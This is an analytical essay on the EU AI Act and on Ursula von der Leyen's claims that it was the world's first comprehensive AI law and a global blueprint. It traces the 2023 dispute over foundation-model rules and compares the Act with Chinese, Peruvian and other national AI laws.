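# Ursula von der Leyen's claim that the EU AI Act was a world first

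## What von der Leyen said about the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Ursula von der Leyen has been President of the Commission since December 2019. When negotiators agreed on the Act's content in December 2023, she called it "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework" on AI worldwide. She had also said that Europe should set a model for other countries, and she later said that it had done so. Being first is separate from being a model, because other countries may copy a later law or none at all.

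### How the EU made the Act, and what is in it

An EU law like the AI Act begins as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must both approve it. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in private meetings called trilogues. The last trilogue on the AI Act ran for 37 hours, as Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, wrote on 8 December 2023 in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). It produced a political agreement, which Parliament and the Council still had to adopt as law. The text was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to JURIST's *EU artificial intelligence act officially enters into force* (2024).

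Under the Act's risk-based approach, duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives examples from each of the four tiers. Spam filters pose minimal risk and face no obligations. Chatbots pose a "transparency risk", so they must tell people that they are machines. Recruitment software is high-risk and must meet strict requirements, including on data quality and human oversight. Social scoring, in which a government or company rates people, poses an unacceptable risk, and the Act bans it. The tier depends on the purpose the maker intends for the system, as the Commission explained in a Q&A that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

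A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has no single intended purpose, so the Act handles it separately. Its maker must give information to the companies that build products on it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Commission considers that the model poses "systemic risk", and the maker must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

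Discussions of the Act often mention the Brussels effect, which is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies follow them worldwide or because foreign legislatures copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

### From "pattern" to "blueprint": the speeches of 2019 and 2023

Von der Leyen's own texts are the best evidence of what she claimed and how her wording shifted. They do not show what the Act went on to do, and they reveal little about her private views, because several people usually work on a Commission president's speeches, and one of the texts used here was also translated.

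The earliest case is from 27 November 2019, when von der Leyen presented her team of commissioners to the European Parliament, days before she took office. Parliament approved the team by 461 votes to 157, as ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI* reported. Her digital policy programme had six points. The first named AI as one of several technologies that Europe must master, and the fourth, on data, mentioned it again. In the official English text, *Speech by President-elect von der Leyen in the European Parliament Plenary* (von der Leyen, 2019), she said that with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "we set the pattern for the world", and that Europe had to do the same with AI.

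She spoke those lines in German. The record of the speech as delivered, von der Leyen (2019), in *Speech in the European Parliament Plenary Session*, has "den Rahmen für die Welt gesetzt", which is closer to "set the framework for the world". The difference is small, but a framework leaves more for other countries to fill in than a pattern does. "Pattern" is the translator's word, so it doesn't prove that she expected other countries to copy EU law clause by clause.

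The passage also covers less than it seems to when quoted alone. In it, von der Leyen was concerned with handling personal data responsibly and protecting a person's digital identity. She did not mention high-risk systems or bans. She used the phrase "global standard setters" in the same speech, but about industry and climate policy.

Von der Leyen had promised to put forward AI legislation in her first 100 days, according to ITPro. In early 2020, the Commission called for clear rules on high-risk systems in fields such as health, policing and transport, as Silicon Republic reported, but it did not propose a bill until April 2021. In 2023, she described the promise slightly differently, as one to set out "a legislative approach" within 100 days.

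Von der Leyen (2023) made the claim on 13 September 2023 in *2023 State of the Union Address*, the yearly speech in which the Commission President sets out plans to Parliament. ChatGPT had appeared by then, and the tone on AI had changed. She read out the one-sentence warning, signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then proposed a global framework with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The AI Act was part of the guardrails. She called it "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law" and said, "Our AI Act is already a blueprint for the whole world."

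This is the strongest claim about foreign influence in any of her texts on the Act, and she made it while the Act was still a bill. Parliament and the Council were negotiating it, with the next trilogue due on 2 October, as Mangin noted at the time in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. In her next sentence, she urged them to adopt the rules as soon as possible. A bill can serve as a blueprint in the loose sense that foreign officials can study it, but "already" and "the whole world" claim much more, and she named no country that was following it.

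Von der Leyen probably called the Act "pro-innovation" to reassure companies. In the same speech, she announced that the EU would open its public supercomputers to AI start-ups, and she spoke approvingly of the voluntary commitments that seven large technology companies had made in the United States. Read strictly, the term limits her claim to the Act being first among comprehensive laws that also favour innovation.

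The other two pillars show that she did not expect the Act alone to be enough abroad. She wanted an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. She also wanted "minimum global standards", which Europe would pursue "together with partners".

### The statement of 9 December 2023

Apart from her remarks at the Bletchley Park summit that November, von der Leyen's next major statement on the Act was her reaction to the deal. She first responded in a post on X on 8 December, calling the Act "a global first". White & Case's briefing *Dawn of the EU's AI Act* (2023) gives the source and date. Dataconomy printed a longer version, which also called the Act "a unique legal framework". Her reaction also circulates in English as "a world first", as in Eunews (2023), but that wording appears to be a translation of a translation.

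The next day, von der Leyen issued a fuller text, *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023). Its few paragraphs contain half a dozen claims, some of which can be checked much more fully than others.

She began by saying that the Act "is the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on Artificial Intelligence worldwide". Because of the word "comprehensive", an older law on a single use of AI would not refute her claim, though it would refute JURIST's later description of the Act as the first legislation on AI in the world. Whether her narrower claim holds depends on what other countries had enacted by then. She also used the present tense, although on 9 December nobody outside the negotiations could read the agreed text. White & Case told its clients that even basic details, such as the exact definition of an AI system, remained unknown.

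Von der Leyen went directly from calling the Act a "first" to calling it "historic", linking the two with "So". "Historic" is a judgement about the Act's importance, which depends on what the Act later achieves. Her next claim, that the Act "transposes European values to a new era", is nearly as hard to test, though it has some content. She said the Act would guarantee safety and fundamental rights, and the bans partly support this. In its questions and answers, the Commission justified them on the ground that the banned uses violate fundamental rights and so contravene EU values. Her appeal to values is also consistent with 2019, when she wanted European rules on AI because "in Europe we start with the human being".

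She also wrote that the agreement "focuses regulation on identifiable risks". This is accurate for most of the Act. A regulator can identify what could go wrong with software that sorts job applications, for example, and set duties to match. The description fits the most capable general-purpose models much less well. When asked why the threshold of 10^25 operations was appropriate, the Commission answered that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". The EU was regulating these models because it could not yet identify their risks, and it used computing power as a stand-in. The statement also omits the extinction warning that she had read to Parliament three months earlier. "Identifiable risks" is the language of product safety, and it would have sounded more comfortable to companies worried about over-regulation.

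She also said that the agreement "provides legal certainty and opens the way for innovation in trustworthy AI". Both claims were predictions. Companies did not yet have a final text, and much of what the high-risk rules would require in practice depended on technical standards that the European standards bodies had not yet written. A better argument for her claim, which she did not spell out, was that a single set of rules for the whole EU offers some certainty compared with 27 national laws.

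She was more modest about the Act's influence abroad than she had been in September. She said it would "make a substantial contribution to the development of global guardrails for trustworthy AI", and that this work would continue in the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G20 and the UN. She cited the G7's new guiding principles and its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. She did not repeat the phrase "blueprint for the whole world", so the September line should clearly not be taken as her settled formula. The reason for the change cannot be established from one text, though a formal statement on a legal agreement calls for more caution than a speech to a full chamber.

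Much of the rest of the statement is about funding and computing power. Von der Leyen recalled the decision to open the EU's supercomputers to start-ups and smaller firms, which she expected to cut the time needed to train an AI model from months to weeks. She put EU spending on AI research and innovation at more than 1 billion euros a year. She also promoted the AI Pact, under which companies would promise to meet key obligations before the law required it. About 100 companies had expressed interest. She thus presented the Act as part of a bargain that also included public support for European AI firms.

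Readers often see a shorter version of von der Leyen's statement, quoted in the European Commission's press release of the same day, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The quotation keeps "first-ever", "historic" and the line on values but leaves out legal certainty, the supercomputers and the billion euros. It also uses "global rules and principles for human-centric AI" where the statement has "global guardrails". "Rules" sounds more like law than "guardrails", but both texts carry her name and the same date, so the difference looks like editing rather than a change of position.

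### August 2024, and who said what

When the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the Commission's press office described it as "the world's first comprehensive regulation on artificial intelligence" in *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The copy of the release that IEU Monitoring published does not quote von der Leyen. It quotes only Breton and Margrethe Vestager, then the executive vice-president responsible for digital policy.

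Von der Leyen posted about the Act on X (European Newsroom, 2024). *EU law on artificial intelligence comes into force from today* (Baccini, 2024) quotes her in English as calling it "Europe's pioneering framework for innovative and safe AI". She said it would drive the development of AI that Europeans can trust and would help small firms and start-ups bring products to market. "Pioneering" suggests the Act was early but does not quite assert that it was first. She mentioned only European beneficiaries and made no claim about the rest of the world.

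Another remark from that day is less well sourced than the post. JURIST quoted her as saying that the Act creates "new guardrails" to protect people and gives businesses "clear rules and certainty". The quotation goes back at least to an AFP report on the Act's entry into force, which The Star published as *In world first, EU's sweeping AI law enters into force* (2024). Baccini also quotes the remark and dates it to 1 August, though a translator rendered "guardrails" as "new stakes". None of the three gives the occasion. The words are probably hers, and they repeat the December theme of legal certainty.

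Her colleagues and the press offices often made bolder claims than she did. Breton argued in December 2023 that whoever makes rules first has an advantage in setting the global standard, and that companies had tried to stop the EU for that reason. In *World's First AI Law*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) compared the Act's expected influence to that of the GDPR, directly above a quotation from von der Leyen in which she made no such comparison.

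| Speaker | Occasion | On being first | On influence abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | Own statement, 8 December 2023 | EU is "the first continent to set clear rules" | Europe as "global standard-setter" |
| von der Leyen | Own statement, 9 December 2023 | "first-ever comprehensive legal framework" | "substantial contribution" to global guardrails |
| Věra Jourová, Commission vice-president | European Commission press release, 9 December 2023 | "first comprehensive legislation addressing the risk of AI technologies" | No claim |
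| Diplomatic service | EEAS web page on the December deal | "first global legislator to pioneer an AI law" | A precedent like the GDPR |
| Breton | Press release, 1 August 2024 | "world-first framework" | "Europe's leadership in trustworthy AI" |
| Vestager | Press release, 1 August 2024 | No claim | No claim |
| von der Leyen | Post on X, 1 August 2024 | "pioneering framework" | No claim |

The phrase "Brussels effect" does not appear in any of these statements, or in what von der Leyen said about AI in 2019 or September 2023. Others have applied it to the Act. In *The European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an article on the website of the telecoms company Telefónica, Casado Oliva wrote that the EU was seeking to repeat with AI the "Brussels effect" of the GDPR. That is a reasonable interpretation of von der Leyen's 2019 speech, because she also cited the GDPR as a precedent and drew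 the same lesson from it.

The idea of a Brussels effect fits von der Leyen's later texts less well, because in December 2023 she was counting on both international institutions and other countries' cooperation. Bradford, in an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, defined the market-driven form of the effect as the EU's "unilateral ability to regulate global markets", and her 2012 article stresses that the EU can achieve it without either.

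## The dispute over foundation models before the deal

Von der Leyen's claim that the AI Act "focuses regulation on identifiable risks" is hardest to reconcile with its rules for general-purpose AI models, which most people in the 2023 debate called foundation models. Those rules nearly caused the whole Act to fail a month before she made the claim. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that make the models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Drafts, official notes and reporting from the time show how the text moved between the two positions.

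### A proposal built on uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems largely by what their makers intended them for. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) counted this among the proposal's shortcomings. Classifying by intended purpose works for recruitment software, whose maker can declare its purpose. A large language model can also screen job applicants, but it can write poetry or explain a blood test too, and its maker may have had none of these uses in mind.

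A ten-person firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is selling a high-risk system. It is therefore responsible for data quality and testing, although it collected none of the training data and cannot inspect the model. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that responsibility could fall to "parties unable to uphold their duties", or to nobody.

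In March 2023, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that such systems can't be clearly divided into risky and not risky because of their scale and breadth. According to Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023), they suggested borrowing from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which includes duties to mitigate "systemic risks". The AI Act's negotiators later adopted the same term.

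The Council and Parliament both tried to fill the gap. The Council's new Article 4b covered general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, and left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. In Article 28b, Parliament wrote requirements into the law for foundation *models*, which applied before anyone built the model into a product. Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

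### Von der Leyen at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, von der Leyen spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Commission published her text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), "as prepared", so her spoken words may have differed.

Von der Leyen said that one of the AI Act's basic principles was "to focus regulation only on the high risks", which an opponent of rules for models could have cited. Shortly before, however, she had told companies that their responsibility should grow with a model's capability and risks. She also called for binding rules, and for public authorities to have powers of intervention as a "complement and backstop to self regulation". Regulating only high risks is compatible with tying responsibility to capability if a very capable model counts as a high risk however its customers use it. She did not say this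 explicitly, but the Act's later rules for the largest models rest on the same idea.

She also described a European AI Office that could oversee the most advanced models and enforce common rules for them in all 27 member states. It would fit into a wider framework with four pillars: independent scientists able to evaluate AI, accepted standards for safety testing, routine reporting of serious incidents, and a system of alerts. All four have rough counterparts in the final Act, but this does not prove that she put them there, since she was describing an international system and said that talks on the office were under way. She did publicly oppose leaving the most capable models to self-regulation alone, sixteen days before three of the EU's largest governments proposed something close to that.

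### The three governments' paper

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, had proposed a graded approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. In the second week of November, France and Germany led a push to withdraw the proposal, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a negotiating meeting early, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

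On 18 November, the three governments circulated an informal position paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They supported the Act as a whole. They mainly argued that it regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the applications. They concluded that the law should cover general-purpose systems and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powers it.

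The governments gave two further reasons. They opposed "un-tested norms" for a young technology, and they wanted European companies to be able to "emerge and carry our voice and values" in the global AI race.

They called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". It would have required little of each developer beyond publishing a model card, which sets out what a model can do and where its limits lie. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could draft guidelines and check the cards. No sanctions would apply at first, so a company that ignored its code of conduct in the early years would have risked little more than bad publicity. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the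 problem, a sanction system "could then be set up" after an impact assessment.

The objection to untested rules had some merit, because the Commission had designed its 2021 proposal around uses of AI, and lawmakers added the rules for models during the negotiations. But the paper did not adequately address the problem facing the ten-person firm with the recruitment tool. A model card would have given the firm some information about the model, but there would have been no sanction if the card was wrong or incomplete.

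### The lobbying

Accounts at the time linked the governments' position to two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital economy minister until 2022, led its lobbying. Meyer described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. France and Germany themselves reportedly argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral.

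Larger companies wanted much the same thing. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) cautioned against a multi-tier framework and asked negotiators to reject a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". It also warned that the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says Mistral and Aleph Alpha had the decisive influence. By its count, 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. That figure measures access to the Commission, which later proposed binding rules for models, so it explains little about why the French, German and Italian governments opposed them. The start-ups' links to their governments are well reported, but a government that wants a national AI industry could have reached the same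 position without much persuading.

### Parliament's reply and the Commission's compromise

Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept the proposal. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for. An unnamed parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

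Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties and if models posing systemic risks faced binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. But as late as 27 November, the Spanish presidency told them it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

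By then the Commission had proposed a compromise that kept two tiers, against the three governments' wishes, but lightened the duties and relied heavily on codes of practice. The presidency attached a version dated 28 November to a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations". A model would enter the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

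The draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), cut the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and dropped the test based on business users. It limited the duty to evaluate models, which had applied to all makers, to those in the upper tier, and added adversarial testing for that tier. These changes made the upper tier larger and stricter, as Parliament wanted, and freed smaller developers, such as the European start-ups, from the evaluation duty.

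### The final trilogue

The last trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the model rules in a first session of 22 hours, stopped at 1 pm on Thursday, and met again from 9 am on Friday until shortly before midnight. Friday's session, which made up the rest of the famous 37 hours, dealt with banned practices and national security rather than foundation models. The Council seemed to have the upper hand on those issues, whereas on models Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

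Parliament may have given way on police use of AI in return for its earlier win on models, but trilogues are private, and the drafts show only what changed, not who gave up what in return. It is also unclear whether von der Leyen shaped the Commission's compromise closely or simply approved it. The compromise followed the principle she had stated at Bletchley Park, that responsibility should rise with capability. But press accounts of the negotiations credit the text to the Commission as an institution, and Breton, whose department was to house the AI Office, gave the detailed account of the last session.

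### What the negotiators agreed

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two requirements do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, with their weights and key information public, unless they pose systemic risk.

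The extra duties for models with systemic risk cover testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires state-of-the-art testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and security that extends to the model's hardware.

The Act included the codes the three governments wanted, but gave them a different role. A company may follow a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. If it neither follows a code nor meets a European harmonised standard, it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

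| | Joint paper, 18 November | Draft, 28 November | Draft, 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | Opposed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger for upper tier | None | 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Duty to evaluate | Results on model card | All models | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Duty to report serious incidents | None | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
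| Role of codes | Instead of legal duties | Way to comply | Way to comply | Way to comply |

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, confirms the threshold of 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more operations than this has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the upper tier. The Commission can also decide to place a model there if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold counts all the operations in training, regardless of speed. Reaching it cost an estimated tens of millions of euros in late 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

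By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold, so its maker would have both sets of duties. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need about 6.3 × 10^24. That is below the threshold, so its maker would have only the basic duties unless the Commission decided otherwise. Under the 10^26 threshold in the November draft, neither model would have entered the upper tier on computing power alone. ANSA's *Amid controversy and pressure, EU code on AI models arrives* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of models with systemic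 risk.

Parliament did not get everything it wanted. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory and two other lobbying watchdogs complained that the final rules largely exempted general-purpose AI. The complaint is fair for models below the threshold, whose makers have no general duty to reduce risks, but wrong for the largest models, which are subject to a binding tier that the three governments had opposed. Macron criticized the deal afterwards, which suggests that the French government did not regard it as a win.

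In the note of 28 November, the presidency wrote that no authority anywhere had been able to enforce rules for general-purpose models before the AI Office. The European Commission made a much broader claim in its press release of 9 December, calling the office the first body globally to enforce "binding rules on AI".

### Were the risks "identifiable"?

The November draft poses a problem for von der Leyen's phrase. It justified the upper tier on the ground that a powerful model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. By 6 December the drafters had removed that explanation from the definition and added a list of possible dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control.

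The phrase is defensible if "identifiable" means that people can name the kinds of harm in advance. The Act also supports her description by requiring developers to test for such harms "with a view to identifying" them. But the amount of computation is enough to trigger the extra duties, even if nobody has identified a danger in a particular model. Von der Leyen herself had told the Bletchley Park audience that "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested". Her description does not fit this part of the Act if it means, more strictly, that regulators know the risk first and then write a rule for it.

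Critics went further and argued that the model rules abandoned the risk-based approach. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, called the negotiating positions of Parliament and the member states a "major departure" from it. They had a point about the method of regulation, since the maker of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to carry out adversarial testing even if every customer used it only to filter spam, which the Act treats as a minimal-risk use. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

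The best reply is that the older part of the Act relies on proxies too. The law lists recruitment as high-risk because harm is likely and serious enough, even though not every recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly. Computing power can be a similar proxy for models, and according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A flaw in a widely used model can also spread to thousands of products at once, which a regulator looking at one use at a time could easily miss.

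The model rules therefore extend the principle that duties should grow with risk, but they measure risk differently from the original proposal. How well they apply the principle depends on the proxy they use for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing the threshold, so a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the models it was meant for. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect such changes. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

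## Whether the Act was first and whether other countries followed

Other governments had binding rules on AI before the EU did. China had three sets in force by August 2023, and Peru published a general AI law that July, five months before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. How much this matters depends on which EU claim to be first is being assessed. Von der Leyen called the Act the first *comprehensive* legal framework on AI. The main text of the European Commission's web page on the Act repeats her wording, but the summary above it omits "comprehensive" and calls the Act "the first-ever legal framework on AI". The Commission went further in its December 2023 press release, claiming that the AI Office and the national authorities would be the first in the world to enforce binding rules on AI.

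### Earlier rules in China

The oldest of the Chinese rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover the algorithms that online services use to rank, filter and recommend content. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated them in full as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Services must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and may not exploit consumers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. A service able to sway public opinion must register its algorithm within ten working days of launch. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, but regulators can also suspend a service's updates.

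Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and other AI-generated content, followed on 10 January 2023. Companies must label synthetic voices, swapped faces and chatbot text that could mislead the public, according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a translation in an online archive of AI laws. Makers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person shown or heard. Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require lawful training data and steps against discrimination, according to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), but apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China.

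The summary on the Commission's web page is therefore wrong. Government departments issued the Chinese rules, whereas a legislature passed the AI Act, but the Chinese rules bind companies and carry penalties, which is enough for a "legal framework" in any ordinary sense. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a commentary that the Washington think tank CSIS published in translation, called the 2022 rules the first in the world specifically for recommendation algorithms.

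The claim about the AI Office is wrong for the same reason. On 20 June 2023, before the AI Office existed, China's internet regulator published a list of 41 registered deep synthesis providers, according to *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) in the state newspaper Global Times. Registration is a mild form of enforcement, but the regulator could already fine companies that failed to register, so the European Commission's claim was false when it issued the press release. The Spanish presidency's narrower claim, about rules for general-purpose models, is more accurate because China mostly regulates services rather than the models behind them, although the Chinese list included PLATO, a large model from the technology company Baidu.

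### Peru and the word "comprehensive"

The three sets of Chinese rules do little to weaken von der Leyen's own claim, because they concern online services. An employer that runs a CV-sorting program on its own computers would probably fall outside them, whereas the AI Act treats such a program as high-risk.

Peru is a harder case, because its Law 31814 covers AI in general. The official text, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), defines AI systems, adopts a risk-based approach as a principle and makes a department of the prime minister's office responsible for supervising AI nationwide. But it has only five numbered articles after the principles, compared with 113 in the AI Act. It bans nothing, lists no high-risk systems and sets no penalties. Congress left the details to a regulation due within 90 working days, which the government took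 more than two years to issue.

Peru was first if "comprehensive" means only that a law covers AI in every sector, but the EU was first if the law must also contain detailed duties, bans and penalties. The second meaning is more natural, and CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, seems to use the word this way. It credits Peru with the first specific legal framework for AI in Latin America, but reports that the EU's is considered the most comprehensive so far. In 2023, White & Case used the more exact phrase "comprehensive horizontal AI regulation", where "horizontal" means that a law applies across sectors.

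The word "comprehensive" still leaves some room for argument. The Act excludes military uses and places no obligations on spam filters, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) calls it only "(quasi-)comprehensive". Colorado's governor signed a law on high-risk AI on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council gave the EU Act its final approval. That law covers decisions such as hiring and lending but is mainly about discrimination, so von der Leyen's claim is true, though it would be false without the word "comprehensive".

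### Bradford's conditions, applied to AI

Under Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, EU rules become companies' worldwide practice when five conditions are met. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, and the will to make them stricter than other countries' rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere to escape them (an inelastic target). Companies must also find it too costly to make one version of a product for the EU and another for everyone else (non-divisibility).

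The EU has about 450 million consumers, so it meets the condition on market size. It is strict about banned and high-risk uses but imposes few requirements on most other AI. It has long experience of regulating product safety, although much of the technical detail for AI was still unwritten when the Act passed. Moving abroad does little to help a company avoid the Act, which covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

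Non-divisibility is the condition that causes the most trouble, as Alex Engler explained in a 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to run a separate European version. But a firm that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes different models for different languages and job openings, so it can follow the Act for European customers and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for others.

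General-purpose models fall in between. A developer that has spent tens of millions of euros on training is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe, so duties that affect training or testing before release should spread beyond Europe. But a developer can switch on a label or a warning in one country alone. Crum doubts that the condition holds for most AI products, because customers can swap one model for another much more easily than they can leave a social network.

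### What researchers expected

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most confident forecast, concluding that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They started from von der Leyen's 2019 speech, which they took as a call for a GDPR for AI. They expected companies to apply the high-risk rules abroad for medical devices and some worker-management software, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would have left most AI products unaffected.

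Siegmann and Anderljung also described four ways foreign governments might come to adopt similar laws. A government might admire the EU's rules and copy them, or accept them through international negotiations. Its own companies might already follow the EU's rules and want the same rules at home. Or the EU might make adopting similar rules a condition of trade.

Engler expected the Act to have less influence outside Europe. He thought it would strongly affect AI inside regulated products, because manufacturers save money by making every unit the same way, but he pointed out that foreign companies and governments would also help shape the technical standards. He predicted that websites everywhere would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since the notice costs almost nothing. He expected little change outside Europe for most localised software.

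Crum summarises a different worry from Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who argued that the Act uses the tools of product safety law to protect fundamental rights, although those tools suit faulty machines better than unfair decisions. A country that copied the Act would copy this weakness too. The EU could then export its law while reducing the reach of its policy of protecting rights. Their argument about the risk is persuasive, but it depends on many countries copying the Act closely, and few have.

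### What other governments did

| Place | Law or policy | Relation to the EU model |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Regulation of September 2025 with bans and a high-risk list | Copied in part |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Adapted |
| Vietnam | AI law passed in December 2025, with duties by level of risk | Adapted |
| Brazil | Bill with risk tiers, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Adapted, in a bill |
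| Canada | Bill on high-impact systems, which lapsed in January 2025 | Adapted, never enacted |
| Colorado | Law of 2024 on high-risk decisions, which legislators postponed in 2025 | Adapted, more narrowly |
| California | Law of 2025 on developers of the most capable models | Own approach |
| Japan | Law of 2025 to promote AI, without penalties | Declined |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for each sector instead of one general law | Declined |

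Von der Leyen had some basis for calling the Act "already a blueprint" in September 2023, because Canada and Brazil were both working on bills that resembled the EU's proposal. But neither had enacted one, and Canada's bill later lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, found in 2025 that the EU's rules were "inspiring few others". Brazil's bill had reached the lower house by then, after industry pressure weakened some of its provisions on high-risk AI.

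South Korea is the most important test, because it has a large technology industry and did pass a general law. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with the science ministry, but the law contains no bans like the EU's, and CEPA puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about 21,000 euros. Under the AI Act, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover, or 300 million euros for a company with a turnover of 10 billion. Bologa also contrasts Korea's light procedure with Europe's heavy inspections before launch, but this is less convincing because the Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Korea borrowed the idea of stricter duties for riskier systems but backed it with much smaller fines. Its law also took full effect sooner than the EU's, whose high-risk rules have been postponed.

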